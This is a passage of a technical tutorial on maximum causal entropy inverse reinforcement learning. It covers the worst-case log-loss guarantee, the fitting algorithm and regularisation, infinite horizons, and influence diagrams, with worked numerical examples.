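The loaded die came with a guarantee: the maximum entropy forecaster has the smallest worst-case average loss. Ziebart and colleagues extend it to sequences of choices, building on work by Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid. Their Theorem 3 concerns a forecaster who predicts with a policy P and an adversary who picks the demonstrator's true policy P̃. It states that the maximum causal entropy policy is the choice of P that minimises

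max over P̃ of E[−log P(A||S)],

where the expected value is over the actions and states that P̃ produces. The guarantee has these conditions:

- The forecaster knows the dynamics, and the adversary can't change them.
- The adversary's policy must have the known feature averages.
- States arrive one at a time, and the forecaster predicts each action from the states and actions so far.

The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, so the formula, read literally, would reward the forecaster for giving low probabilities to what the demonstrator does. The theorem's wording, "minimizes the worst case prediction log-loss", makes the intended meaning clear, and Ziebart (2010) describes the result the same way in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*.

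The theorem follows from the form of the solution. If the forecaster uses the maximum causal entropy policy, its loss −log P(A||S) is a constant set by the starting state, minus the weighted feature totals θ · F, plus a luck term for every transition. The luck term is the value of the state that came up minus the average value of the states that could have come up. It averages zero under the given dynamics, whatever policy the adversary picks. The feature averages are also fixed, so the forecaster's average loss is the same against every allowed policy, and it equals the maximum causal entropy. If the adversary picks the maximum causal entropy policy, any other forecaster's average loss is higher by the divergence between that policy and the forecast.

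This argument fails for the alternatives. In the latent CRF model, the luck term compares the new state's value with the log-average, so its average is no longer zero and depends on how often the demonstrator gambles. With joint entropy, the loss includes the bonus for randomness, which the adversary can change by picking a policy that visits more random or less random situations. Maximising joint entropy protects a forecaster who has to predict both states and actions, but there is no need to predict the states when the dynamics are known.

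In the gamble, the only feature is the amount won, which averages zero for every policy, so the adversary can pick any policy for the demonstrator. A forecaster who assigns probability 0.5 to gambling loses 1 bit on average whichever policy the adversary picks. If the demonstrator always plays safe, a forecaster who assigns 0.667 loses 1.585 bits, and one who assigns 0.790 loses 2.252 bits.

*Maximum Causal Entropy Correlated Equilibria for Markov Games*, which applies the principle to several players at once, restates the guarantee in terms of betting. At uniform odds, a bettor who divides her money according to the maximum causal entropy probabilities has the highest worst-case growth rate. If bets on the demonstrator's choice in the gamble pay two for one, staking half her money on each action keeps her wealth constant. Staking 79% on the risky action and 21% on the safe one would leave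 her with 42% of her money after one safe choice.

The guarantee applies only to predicting actions under this scoring rule, and it assumes that the dynamics and the feature averages are correct. It does not imply that the weights are the demonstrator's real reward.

### The pursuit-evasion experiment

Ziebart and colleagues compared the latent CRF model with maximum causal entropy in a simulated game of pursuit and evasion. Three agents take turns moving on a four-by-four grid. Each agent's mobility, the probability that an attempted move succeeds, is between 0.2 and 1. Each agent also has a utility between −1 and 1 for sharing a square with each of the others. A positive utility makes an agent a pursuer and a negative one makes it an evader. There is no capture, so play continues after agents meet.

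The researchers drew mobilities and utilities at random for six settings. They computed optimal policies for a range of planning horizons, giving each agent full knowledge of the others' utilities and future policies. To make the behaviour less predictable, they picked a horizon at random and sampled an action from the optimal policy for that horizon. Some of the resulting play was elaborate. For example, one evader would help its pursuer corner a more desirable evader to avoid being caught itself.

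Each setting had five runs of 40 time steps for training and one for testing. The models were given the mobilities but had to learn the utilities from the training runs. Because no agent's policy was known in advance, the causal entropy method updated one agent at a time while holding its estimates of the others' policies fixed. This procedure is not guaranteed to find the best overall solution.

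The measure of success was perplexity per action. A perplexity of 3 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely actions, so lower is better. (The printed formula is the average log probability, without the minus sign and exponential that would turn it into a perplexity.) A scatter plot shows one model's perplexity against the other's for three agents in each of six settings. Ziebart and colleagues report that maximum causal entropy consistently did better, but they give no table of the values, so the size of the advantage has to be read off the plot.

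The latent CRF model overvalues risky actions because it takes the log of the average exponentiated value, whereas causal entropy uses the average value itself. Suppose an agent with a mobility of 0.2, meaning its moves succeed 20% of the time, attempts a move worth 3 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The average value is 0.6, but the latent CRF model values the attempt at ln(0.2e³ + 0.8) ≈ 1.57. If the alternative is worth 0, the probability of attempting the move is 0.65 under causal entropy and 0.83 under the latent CRF model.

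The experiment supports this explanation, but the test favours causal entropy. The simulated agents maximised expected utility, which is how the causal entropy model values actions, so the data contained no taste for risk that the latent CRF model could have captured. The 18 comparisons are also not independent, because the three agents in each setting come from the same runs. The results show that the latent CRF model predicts badly when agents maximise expected utility, but not whether people behave this way.

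### When the choice makes no difference

If every action has a single possible outcome, the world adds no entropy of its own, and joint and causal entropy differ at most by the fixed entropy of the starting state. The latent CRF model agrees with them too, because the log-average of e^value over one outcome is just its value. Gleave and Toyer show that with a fixed starting state, the probability of every feasible trajectory is then

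P(trajectory) = e^(total reward) / Z,

which is the formula from 2008. Literal conditional entropy is still different. The four buttons have deterministic effects, and maximising H(A|S) still rules out two of them.

Even in random environments, joint and causal entropy select the same policy if the next state is equally uncertain after every action. The latent CRF model also agrees with causal entropy if each action's possible outcomes are equally valuable, because there are then no lucky outcomes for the model to favour.

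The deterministic case matters in practice because the trajectory formula is easier to approximate when the dynamics are unknown. Gleave and Toyer describe two methods, guided cost learning and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, that use neural networks to scale inverse reinforcement learning to large problems. The first relies on the trajectory formula, and many of the main theoretical results for the second hold only in deterministic environments. In highly random environments, such methods can bring back the errors that causal entropy removes.

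## How to set up and solve the maximum causal entropy problem

After choosing causal entropy as the objective, the modeller has to find the policy that maximises it. The two-step example is small enough to solve by hand. The state S₂ still matches the first action A₁ nine times in ten, but the chooser can now pick both actions, and an observer who has recorded many runs wants to model her.

### Setting up the problem

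The setup has four steps:

1. Fix the known process. Here this is the dynamics, P(S||A delayed), which make S₂ equal to A₁ with probability 0.9.
2. Choose the features. The first feature is 1 if S₂ = 1, and the second is 1 if A₂ = S₂. Otherwise they are 0.
3. Estimate the feature totals, F̃, from the demonstrations. Suppose that S₂ = 1 in 74% of runs and A₂ = S₂ in 90%, so F̃ = (0.74, 0.90).
4. Write the optimisation. Maximise H(A||S) over all policies P(A||S), subject to E[F(S,A)] = F̃.

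How well the model predicts depends most on the choice of features. Chen and Ziebart warn that using many narrow features leads to overfitting when data are limited, and that constraints that are too loose give poor predictions.

Chance can also affect the estimated totals. Suppose the chooser picks A₁ = 1 in 80 of 100 runs. The dynamics predict 0.9 · 80 + 0.1 · 20 = 74 runs with S₂ = 1, but by chance there might be 78. To match 78%, a policy has to choose A₁ = 1 with probability 0.85, even though the chooser did so in only 80% of runs. The observer can avoid this error by estimating how often the chooser takes each action and calculating the totals from the known dynamics, which gives 74%. Ziebart and colleagues note that some policy can always achieve totals calculated this way.

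### The Lagrangian and the general policy

The Lagrangian combines the objective and the feature constraints in one expression:

Λ(P,θ) = H(A||S) + θ · (E[F] − F̃).

The list θ has one number, called a multiplier, for each feature. Suppose we hold θ fixed and find the policy that maximises Λ. If this policy matches the feature totals, it solves the original problem. The second term of Λ is zero for every policy that matches the totals, so Λ equals causal entropy for all of them, and none can have higher causal entropy than the policy we found.

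For fixed θ, the term θ · F̃ is constant. Maximising Λ therefore means maximising causal entropy plus the expected value of θ · F, a linear reward whose weights are the multipliers θ.

We can solve this by working backward. At the last action, the chooser has a history of states and earlier actions. Let u(a) be the expected value of θ · F given that history and action a. The policy should maximise

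Σ P(a) [u(a) − ln P(a)],

where P(a) is the probability of action a given the history. Let P*(a) = e^u(a) / Z, where Z is the sum of e^u(a) over all actions. Substituting u(a) = ln P*(a) + ln Z turns the expression into

ln Z − D(P‖P*).

The divergence D is never negative and is zero only if P = P*, so P* is the best choice and its value is ln Z.

The action before it poses the same problem, except that u(a) now also includes the expected entropy of the last action. Continuing back to the start gives the general policy:

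P(aₜ | s₁…sₜ, a₁…aₜ₋₁) ∝ exp( E[θ · F(S,A) − Σ ln P(Aₖ | S₁…Sₖ, A₁…Aₖ₋₁) | s₁…sₜ, a₁…aₜ] ).

The sum runs over the later steps k > t, and ∝ means "proportional to". An action is more likely if it leads to a higher expected reward or to later choices with higher entropy. For example, if two actions have equal expected rewards but one leads to an extra choice between two equally good options, that action's exponent is higher by ln 2, so it is twice as likely.

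Gleave and Toyer reach the same policy by differentiating Λ with respect to each per-step probability, adding a multiplier to make the probabilities in each state sum to 1. The probability of reaching the state multiplies all the other terms, so it cancels when they set the derivative to zero. In a state that the policy never reaches, the derivative doesn't determine the action probabilities, but the backward argument still gives them.

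### What Markov dynamics and additive features simplify

In general, the policy needs a separate action distribution for every history. With five binary actions and a binary state between consecutive actions, there are 341 histories. The policy needs only nine distributions if the next state depends only on the present state and action, and each feature total is a sum of per-step features f(s,a). The reward already earned is the same for every available action, so it cancels when we normalise the probabilities, which then depend only on the present state and the step. There is one possible state at the first step and two at each of the other four, which gives nine distributions.

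The policy then follows from a short recursion:

Qₜ(s,a) = θ · f(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) Vₜ₊₁(s′),

Vₜ(s) = ln Σ e^Qₜ(s,a),

πₜ(a|s) = e^(Qₜ(s,a) − Vₜ(s)).

The first sum is over next states s′ and the second is over actions. At the last step there is no next state, so Q is θ · f(s,a). The second line computes a softened maximum, which is never below the largest Q and exceeds it by at most the log of the number of actions. Many papers call this a "softmax", though elsewhere that name often means the probabilities in the third line. Replacing the softened maximum with an ordinary one gives value iteration, a standard method for finding an optimal policy.

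A policy of this form can poorly describe someone who remembers the past. Heim (2019), in *A Practitioner’s Guide to Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example of ships that enter a channel from the east or the west. Ships from the east go northeast around an island, and ships from the west go northwest. If the state is only a ship's position, the policy can't depend on where the ship came from, and with equal numbers from each side it will give every ship an even chance of going either way. The modeller can fix this by adding the origin to the state. The same approach works for features that link different steps, such as a count of trips that use both the tunnel and a side street.

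### The fitting algorithm

The remaining task is to find the weights θ that minimise g(θ), the largest value of Λ over all policies. For any single policy, Λ is linear in θ, so g is a maximum of linear functions and therefore convex. An algorithm can minimise g by moving downhill without getting stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. Minimising g is the dual problem, and the original optimisation over policies is the primal problem.

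1. Start with all weights at zero.
2. In the backward pass, compute Q, V and π from the last step to the first.
3. In the forward pass, compute Dₜ(s), the probability of being in state s at step t. D₁ is the starting distribution, and Dₜ₊₁(s′) = Σ Dₜ(s) πₜ(a|s) P(s′|s,a), where the sum is over s and a.
4. Compute the model's feature totals, E[F] = Σ Dₜ(s) πₜ(a|s) f(s,a), summing over steps, states and actions.
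5. Replace θ with θ + α(F̃ − E[F]), where α is the step size, and return to the backward pass. Stop when the gaps are small enough.

The gradient of g is E[F] − F̃. We can ignore the effect of θ on the policy because the policy already maximises Λ, so small changes to the policy have no first-order effect on Λ. Each update therefore raises the weight of any feature that the model produces too rarely and lowers the weight of any it produces too often.

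This procedure minimises g, but Gleave and Toyer call it "dual ascent" and Heim calls it gradient ascent. The forward pass that Ziebart and colleagues give has a misprint in the transition probability, where the next action appears instead of the next state.

Heim divides the step size by a counter, which might start at 1,000 and goes up by one with every update, so later steps are smaller. He also divides each trajectory's feature counts by its length before averaging. If the trajectories have different lengths, this gives more weight to the steps of short ones, and the result is no longer an estimate of the feature totals used here.

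### The two-step example, solved

We start with the second action. Copying the state earns θ₂ more than not copying it, so the chooser copies with probability e^θ₂ / (e^θ₂ + 1). Setting this to 0.9 gives e^θ₂ = 9, so θ₂ = ln 9 ≈ 2.197.

The value of S₂ = 1 exceeds the value of S₂ = 0 by θ₁, because the choice that follows is equally good in both states. Choosing A₁ = 1 instead of 0 raises the probability of S₂ = 1 from 0.1 to 0.9, so it is worth 0.8θ₁ more. If p is the probability of A₁ = 1, the first feature requires

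0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.74,

which gives p = 0.8. The odds are then four to one, so 0.8θ₁ = ln 4 and θ₁ = 1.733. The observer has worked out how often the chooser picks A₁ = 1 without using a record of that action, because the dynamics link it to S₂.

The first action has 0.722 bits of entropy and the second has 0.469, so the causal entropy is 1.191 bits. The algorithm approaches the same answer step by step. The table uses a step size of 4.

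| Updates | θ₁ | θ₂ | P(S₂ = 1) | P(A₂ = S₂) | g(θ) in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 2.000 |
| 1 | 0.960 | 1.600 | 0.646 | 0.832 | 1.268 |
| 2 | 1.334 | 1.872 | 0.695 | 0.867 | 1.211 |
| 5 | 1.661 | 2.124 | 0.732 | 0.893 | 1.192 |
| 10 | 1.728 | 2.190 | 0.739 | 0.899 | 1.191 |
| Exact solution | 1.733 | 2.197 | 0.740 | 0.900 | 1.191 |

The last column is an upper bound on the causal entropy of any policy that matches the totals, and the bound is exact at the solution. A step size of 4 is safe here because raising a weight by one unit changes its feature's total by at most 0.25.

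The size of the weights controls how random the policy is. Doubling both weights would raise the probability of A₁ = 1 from 0.8 to 0.941 and the probability of copying from 0.9 to 0.988.

### The connection to maximum likelihood

Choosing the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable gives the same weights. The log probability of the actions in one run is θ · F minus the starting value V₁, minus a luck term for each transition. If the transitions in the record have exactly the frequencies that the dynamics predict, the luck terms average to zero. The average log-likelihood is then θ · F̃ − V₁, which is −g(θ), so maximising it is the same as minimising g. Gleave and Toyer consider this assumption a reasonable approximation for large sets of demonstrations.

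Maximum likelihood and matching the raw total can give different answers on a small record. In the 100-run record, S₂ = 1 came up 78 times instead of the expected 74. Maximum likelihood still gives A₁ = 1 a probability of 0.8, because the chooser picked it 80 times, while matching the total of 78 gives 0.85.

The likelihood view also allows rewards that are not linear in any fixed features, such as the output of a neural network. The backward pass stays the same, and the gradient of the reward replaces the features in the update. Gleave and Toyer point out that the argument from feature matching and maximum entropy no longer applies, although the method still seems to work well in practice.

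### Continuous states and the helicopter experiment

The recursion needs a table of states and actions, but one continuous case has an exact solution. If the next state is a linear function of the present state and action plus Gaussian noise, and the features are squares and products of the state variables and of the action variables, V is always quadratic. The policy is then Gaussian, and its mean is the action an optimal controller would take.

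Ziebart and colleagues used this case to learn to control a simulated helicopter. They added noise to the actions of an optimal hovering controller to produce five imperfect flights of 100 time steps each. They fitted cost functions to these flights with maximum causal entropy and with maximum margin planning, an earlier method that looks for a cost function under which the flights are nearly optimal. They then flew an optimal controller for each fitted cost function and scored it with the original one.

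The maximum margin controller performed poorly, which the researchers attribute to no optimal flight under any cost matching the demonstrated features. The maximum causal entropy controller did better than the demonstrations. When costs are quadratic, the fitted policy generally has the same expected cost as the demonstrations because it matches their average squares and products. Removing the randomness from its actions leaves the optimal controller, and reducing random movement lowers the expected quadratic cost or leaves it unchanged.

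This guarantee depends on the quadratic form. In other problems, the fitted policy still matches the demonstrator's expected reward, but a learner that maximises the fitted reward may follow a very different policy.

### Is the problem convex?

Ziebart and colleagues call the maximum causal entropy problem convex, while Gleave and Toyer say it is not convex in general. Both are right, because they describe the policy with different unknowns.

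Ziebart and colleagues optimize over the entries of the table P(A||S). The constraints are linear in these entries, and causal entropy is concave in them. Gleave and Toyer optimize over the per-step probabilities, so the feature totals contain products of these probabilities.

The two-step example shows the difference if we keep only the requirement that A₂ = S₂ in 90% of runs. Always choosing 1 meets this requirement, because S₂ is then 1 in 90% of runs, and so does always choosing 0. Averaging the per-step probabilities of these two policies gives a policy that flips a separate coin for each action, so A₂ equals S₂ only half the time. Since the average of two allowed policies is not allowed, the problem is not convex in the per-step probabilities. Averaging the tables entry by entry instead gives a policy that flips one coin and uses the result for both actions, and A₂ still equals S₂ in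 90% of runs.

*Maximum Causal Entropy Correlated Equilibria for Markov Games* points out that, in games, constraints on per-step strategies contain products of unknowns, and that using whole sequences as the unknowns makes the problem convex but exponentially large. With Markov dynamics and additive features, the problem is both convex and small if the unknowns are the visit frequencies, meaning the probability of each state and action at each step. The table gives the sizes for the problem with five binary actions.

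| Unknowns | How many | Convex? |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step probabilities for each state | 9 | Not in general |
| Entries of P(A\|\|S) | 512 | Yes |
| Visit frequencies | 18 | Yes |

The frequencies must satisfy a flow condition, which requires the probability of being in a state to equal the total probability of arriving there from the previous step. Both this condition and the feature totals are linear in the frequencies. Dividing the frequency of a state-action pair by the frequency of the state gives the policy.

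The fitting algorithm works for any choice of unknowns. Gleave and Toyer can use per-step probabilities as the unknowns and still apply the standard method for convex problems, because the backward pass finds the global maximum of Λ for any θ, and g is convex in θ.

Problems with several agents can also be non-convex because, when two agents' policies are both unknown, the feature totals contain products of entries from two different tables. Ziebart and colleagues had this problem in their pursuit-evasion game, so they updated one agent at a time. The observed totals could be impossible to match given the current estimates of the other agents, so they recalculated each agent's target from its recorded actions and those estimates.

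### When the weights grow without limit

A fit can fail because no policy can match the required totals. Suppose S₂ = 1 in 95% of recorded runs. Even a chooser who always picks A₁ = 1 reaches only 90%, so the gap never falls below 0.05. With a step size of 4, every update raises θ₁ by at least 0.2, so θ₁ grows without limit. A short record can produce unreachable totals by chance. If the chooser picks A₁ = 1 ten times, there is a 35% chance that S₂ will be 1 all ten times. Wrong dynamics can also make the totals unreachable.

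The weights also grow without limit if the demonstrations are deterministic. Suppose A₂ equals S₂ in every run. A policy can match this, but e^θ₂ / (e^θ₂ + 1) equals 1 only if θ₂ is infinite. In this case the gap shrinks as the weight grows. With a step size of 4, θ₂ is about 8.3 after a thousand updates and 15.2 after a million. The predictions are nearly correct long before then, but the weight mainly reflects how long the program has been running. Similarly, if a policy could produce a feature but the demonstrator never does, that feature's weight heads towards minus infinity.

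Demonstrations from an exactly optimal agent cause this problem unless every action is equally good. With finite weights, the fitted policy gives some probability to every action, including ones that are worse under the demonstrator's reward. It therefore earns less than the demonstrator does, so its feature totals can't equal hers. Ziebart and colleagues rule out both kinds of failure by assuming that the totals are achievable and that the policy gives every action a positive probability.

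The usual remedy is to allow a small error in each total. If the constraint becomes |E[Fᵢ] − F̃ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for each feature i, the function to minimise becomes

g(θ) + Σ εᵢ|θᵢ|.

This is L1 regularisation, a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. With a tolerance of 0.01 in the two-step example, the model needs to reach only 0.73 and 0.89, and the weights fall to 1.637 and 2.091. If A₂ always equals S₂, the model needs to reach only 0.99, and θ₂ is ln 99 = 4.595 instead of infinity. The penalty can also remove unneeded features, because a feature gets a weight of exactly zero if its total is within the tolerance without it.

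The tolerance must be wide enough to include an achievable total. If the recorded total is 95% and the limit is 90%, a tolerance of 0.01 is too small. Adding the squared-weight penalty (λ/2)Σθᵢ² instead always gives a finite answer. This corresponds to subtracting a penalty for squared errors from the causal entropy, with no strict limit on the errors. With λ = 0.01, θ₁ is about 5.8 for the impossible record, and θ₂ is about 3.4 for the chooser who always copies.

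Chen and Ziebart suggest basing the tolerance on the sample size. With 100 runs, an observed total of 0.74 has a standard error of about 0.044, so a tolerance of 0.01 would be far stricter than the data justify. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 1,900 runs.

Regularisation also helps when features are redundant. If we added a third feature for A₂ ≠ S₂, raising its weight and θ₂ by the same amount would never change the policy. The data would determine the policy but not the individual weights. A penalty on the squared weights makes the solution unique by favouring small weights.

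### Infinite horizons

Some tasks, such as managing a queue of aircraft, have no natural last step. The backward pass then has no last step to start from, and both the causal entropy and the feature totals may be infinite. Bloem and Bambos (2014), in *Infinite time horizon maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, solve this by discounting. They multiply the contribution of step t to both quantities by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

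With infinitely many steps ahead at every point, the value of a state no longer depends on the time. The recursion becomes an equation that V must satisfy:

V(s) = ln Σ exp[θ · f(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)],

where the outer sum is over actions. The modeller can start from any guess for V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each application multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9, about 22 applications reduce it tenfold. The result is a stationary policy, which uses the same probabilities at every step.

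In *Infinite Time Horizon Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Bloem and Bambos (2018) show that maximizing discounted causal entropy and maximizing average causal entropy per step can both be made convex problems. For the discounted problem, they also give an algorithm that does not require a model of the dynamics. They tested three versions of it on demonstrations from a simple queuing network inspired by air traffic management.

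The visit frequencies are again suitable unknowns. For each state-action pair, *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* adds up the discounted probabilities over all time and multiplies the total by 1 − γ, so that the frequencies of all pairs sum to 1. The probabilities of whole paths can't be the unknowns because they are not well defined on an infinite horizon.

Gleave and Toyer show that, with discounting, the fit maximises a modified likelihood in which the probability of the action at step t is raised to the power γᵗ. Later actions therefore have less influence on the weights, and the modified likelihoods don't sum to 1 over all trajectories.

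Because real demonstrations end, Gleave and Toyer suggest treating the end of an episode as a move to a final state that repeats forever and has its own learned reward. Many programs instead implicitly fix this reward at zero. The learner will then try to prolong the episode if the rest of the learned reward is always positive, and to end it quickly if the rest is always negative. Prolonging the episode may look like success in a task such as keeping a robot upright. To avoid this problem when comparing algorithms, Gleave and Toyer recommend tasks with a fixed number of steps.

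An objective defined as an average per step needs different mathematics. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* explains that without a discount factor, repeatedly updating V is no longer guaranteed to bring it closer to a solution. Adding a constant to a solution V gives another solution, and the long-run averages are well defined only under further conditions. The paper assumes that the effect of the starting state eventually disappears under every policy.

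The paper restores convergence by removing a part that all the transition distributions share. Suppose the two-step example continued forever, with each state matching the previous action nine times in ten. Each of the two states would then have a probability of at least 0.1 after any action. Subtracting 0.1 from every transition probability makes the probabilities after each action sum to 0.8 instead of 1, which has the same effect on the errors as a discount factor of 0.8. The subtraction changes V by the same amount in every state, so the policy is still correct for the original problem.

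### Estimating the environment from a known policy

The derivation does not require the unknown process to be an agent. In their 2013 paper, Ziebart and colleagues describe the principle as a way to estimate an unknown process from its interactions with a known one. For example, Chen and Ziebart estimate how a machine responds to a known control policy by matching features of the recorded runs.

In the two-step example, suppose we know that A₁ is a fair coin flip but don't know how S₂ depends on it. The only feature is whether S₂ = A₁, and its average is 0.9. The two unknowns are the probabilities that S₂ = A₁ for each value of A₁, and they must average 0.9. The entropy is highest when they are equal, so the method recovers the original dynamics, with a weight of ln 9 on the feature.

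For longer sequences, the recursion has the same form as before, with the roles exchanged. The policy averages over actions, and the soft maximum is over the next observation:

Q(o′,o,a) = θ · g(o′,o,a) + Σ π(a′|o′) V(o′,a′),

V(o,a) = ln Σ e^Q(o′,o,a).

Here g lists the features of an observation o, the control action a and the next observation o′. The probability of o′ is e^(Q(o′,o,a) − V(o,a)). The formula applies to data recorded under the policy of interest. If the data come from another policy, Chen and Ziebart reweight the features by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities. The ratio's denominator is zero wherever the policy of interest never takes the recorded action, so those data need separate treatment.

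Because V includes the later steps, the method without any features gives higher probability to observations that leave more possibilities open afterwards. As with the ball and its three entrances, this makes sense for a chooser who plans but is odd for a machine. Features that record how often each observation occurs at each step would correct this. Chen and Ziebart's paper is an extended abstract without experiments, so it doesn't show how much the problem matters with real machines.

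### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

Recent work keeps the form of the solution and changes what the modeller has to match or learn. In a mean-field game, each of a very large number of agents responds to the whole population's distribution over states. The 2026 paper on average rewards and its predecessor on discounted rewards (revised in 2025) also require the fitted policy to keep the observed population distribution unchanged. Both papers treat this distribution as known. The earlier paper warns that if the modeller optimises over the distribution as well, the result may not be an equilibrium, so individual agents could gain by changing their behaviour.

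The 2026 paper also allows rewards with infinitely many possible features, which it represents using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two situations are. It fits these rewards by gradient ascent on the likelihood and proves that the procedure converges. In two simulated examples, one about the spread of malware and one about consumer choice, the recovered policies were close to the ones that generated the data.

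*Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the principle to learn constraints from the behavior of agents who obey them. A driver might never use a bus lane, for example, even when it would be faster. The method learns both the constraints and a policy that respects them. The paper proves that the method converges when the problem is small enough to represent in a table, and gives a practical version of the method for more complex environments.

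## How to model a decision problem as an influence diagram

An influence diagram represents a decision problem as a directed graph. It can describe the many problems that don't fit a simple sequence of states and actions. A mechanic looking for a fault, for example, deals with parts that affect one another, tests that reveal the condition of only some parts, and several kinds of cost. Ronald Howard and James Matheson introduced these diagrams to decision analysis in the early 1980s, and Ziebart and colleagues adapted them to maximum causal entropy. The graph has three types of node, and its arrows never form a loop.

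| Node | Usual symbol | What the arrows into it show | What the modeller supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Square | What the chooser knows when choosing | The available actions |
| Uncertainty | Circle | What its probabilities depend on | A probability for each value, given the parents |
| Utility | Diamond | What the utility depends on | A utility, or a list of features with unknown weights |

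Heckerman and Shachter call an arrow into a decision an information arc and an arrow into an uncertainty node a relevance arc. An information arc from the traffic to the driver's choice of street means that she knows about the traffic before she chooses, though she may ignore it.

### Utilities as weights

Solving an ordinary influence diagram means finding the decision rules with the highest expected utility. In the maximum causal entropy version, each utility node has a value of θ · F, where F lists features of the node's parents. Ziebart and colleagues use these values as potentials, meaning weights in a probability distribution over decisions. Other things being equal, an action with one more unit of expected utility than another is e times as likely, but the decision-maker still sometimes takes the worse action.

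The scale of the utilities therefore matters, unlike in an ordinary influence diagram. Ziebart and colleagues call the result a maximum causal entropy influence diagram in the abstract of another version of their 2010 paper.

### The reduction

A diagram can be reduced to the standard problem in five steps:

1. Put the decisions in the order in which the chooser makes them.
2. Check perfect recall. Each decision needs arrows from all earlier decisions and from everything the chooser knew when making them, except for information that no longer matters.
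3. Group the uncertainty nodes by the first decision that sees them. The nodes first seen at decision t form the side information sₜ.
4. Average out the nodes that the chooser has not seen. If z stands for their values and h for everything she knows after taking action t, the dynamics are P(sₜ₊₁|h) = Σ P(z|h) P(sₜ₊₁|z,h), and the expected features are E[F|h] = Σ P(z|h) F(z,h). Both sums are over z.
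5. Run the backward and forward passes of the standard fitting algorithm, using the chooser's whole history as the state unless part of it is irrelevant.

A first example needs only three nodes. The decision node is the driver's only choice, between the main road and the side street. The uncertainty node is the traffic, which is jammed on 3/8 of mornings. The utility node has arrows from the other two, and its one feature, delay, is 1 if she takes the main road in a jam. In her record, she is delayed on 1/8 of mornings.

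If there is no arrow from the traffic to her decision, we average over the traffic. The expected delay is 3/8 on the main road and 0 on the side street. To be delayed on 1/8 of mornings, she must take the main road with probability 1/3. The odds against the main road are then two to one, so 3/8 · θ = −ln 2 and the weight on delay is −1.848.

With the arrow added, the driver sees the traffic before she chooses, so she no longer averages over it. On clear mornings neither street causes a delay, and she takes each half the time. In a jam she takes the main road with probability 1/3, which again gives a delay on 1/8 of mornings, but the weight is now only −ln 2 = −0.693. A driver who can't see the traffic risks a delay only 3/8 of the time when she picks the main road, so she must dislike delays more to avoid that road as often as the other driver does in a jam.

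The observer's assumption about what she knew changes the inferred weight by a factor of 8/3, even though the record and the utility node are the same. It also changes how often she is predicted to take the side street, from 9/16 of all mornings if she can see the traffic to 2/3 if she can't, so counting those mornings would help show which diagram is right. An ordinary diagram with either weight would predict that she is never delayed.

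With several decisions, averaging also produces the dynamics. *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information* (Lauritzen and Nilsson, 2001) gives the example of a breeder who keeps a pig for four months and then sells it, for 1,000 kroner if it is healthy or 300 if it has a certain disease. In each of the first three months, a vet tests the pig and the breeder decides whether to pay 100 kroner for an injection. The breeder never observes the pig's health directly. The pig starts out ill with probability 0.1, and the test is positive for 80% of ill pigs and 10% of healthy ones. Each month, an untreated healthy pig falls ill with probability 0.2, and an untreated ill pig stays ill with probability 0.9. An injection lowers these probabilities to 0.1 and 0.5.

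The first test is positive with probability 0.1 · 0.8 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.17, and a pig that tests positive is ill with probability 0.08/0.17 = 0.47. Averaged over the pig's health, the probability of a second positive test a month later is 0.47 if the breeder does not treat the pig and 0.30 if he does. The algorithm requires these transition probabilities, which involve only tests and treatments.

The calculation didn't use the breeder's policy, because he remembers what he did. Suppose instead that he forgets, and knows only that the second month's test was positive. The pig is then ill with probability 0.75 if his policy was never to treat in the first month, but 0.57 if it was always to treat. So we need to know his policy for the first decision to work out the dynamics for the second.

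### Perfect recall and the absent-minded driver

*Belief Propagation for Structured Decision Making* (Liu and Ihler, 2012) defines perfect recall more strictly, with no exception for information that no longer matters. Ziebart and colleagues use a looser condition, which lets the driver forget which route she took if neither the remaining utilities nor the later traffic depends on that route, given the present traffic she has seen.

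Game theorists often illustrate the failure of perfect recall with an absent-minded driver. His route has two motorway exits that look the same to him, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. He must therefore continue with the same probability p at both. He takes the first exit with probability 1 − p, takes the second with probability p(1 − p), and drives past both with probability p².

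Suppose the record shows that he takes the second exit 20% of the time. Feature matching requires

p(1 − p) = 0.2,

which has two solutions, p = 0.276 and p = 0.724. Their average is 0.5, which would have him take the second exit 25% of the time. The set of allowed policies consists of two separate points, so it is not convex.

Earlier, using a table of whole sequences as the unknowns made the problem convex. That doesn't work for this driver, as the average of the two solutions' tables shows.

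| Policy | First exit | Second exit | Past both | Causal entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.276 | 0.724 | 0.200 | 0.076 | 1.086 |
| p = 0.724 | 0.276 | 0.200 | 0.524 | 1.466 |
| Average of the two tables | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 1.485 |
| Best policy with memory | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 1.522 |

The average still gives a 20% chance of leaving at the second exit, but the driver would have to continue with probability 0.5 at the first exit and 0.6 at the second, which requires telling the exits apart. With perfect recall, the averaged table is an allowed policy, and the algorithm finds the solution in the last row, where the driver continues with probability 0.6 at the first exit and 2/3 at the second.

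For the absent-minded driver, the modeller can compare two entropies and choose p = 0.724. With many decisions, there may be far too many separate solutions to compare. The backward pass doesn't help, because it has to solve the second exit before the first, while the driver uses the same probability at both. Over many trips, a fraction 1/(1 + p) of the exits he reaches are first exits. This is 58% for p = 0.724 and 78% for the other solution, so his best estimate of where he is depends on the policy the modeller is trying to find.

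### Diagrams with limited memory

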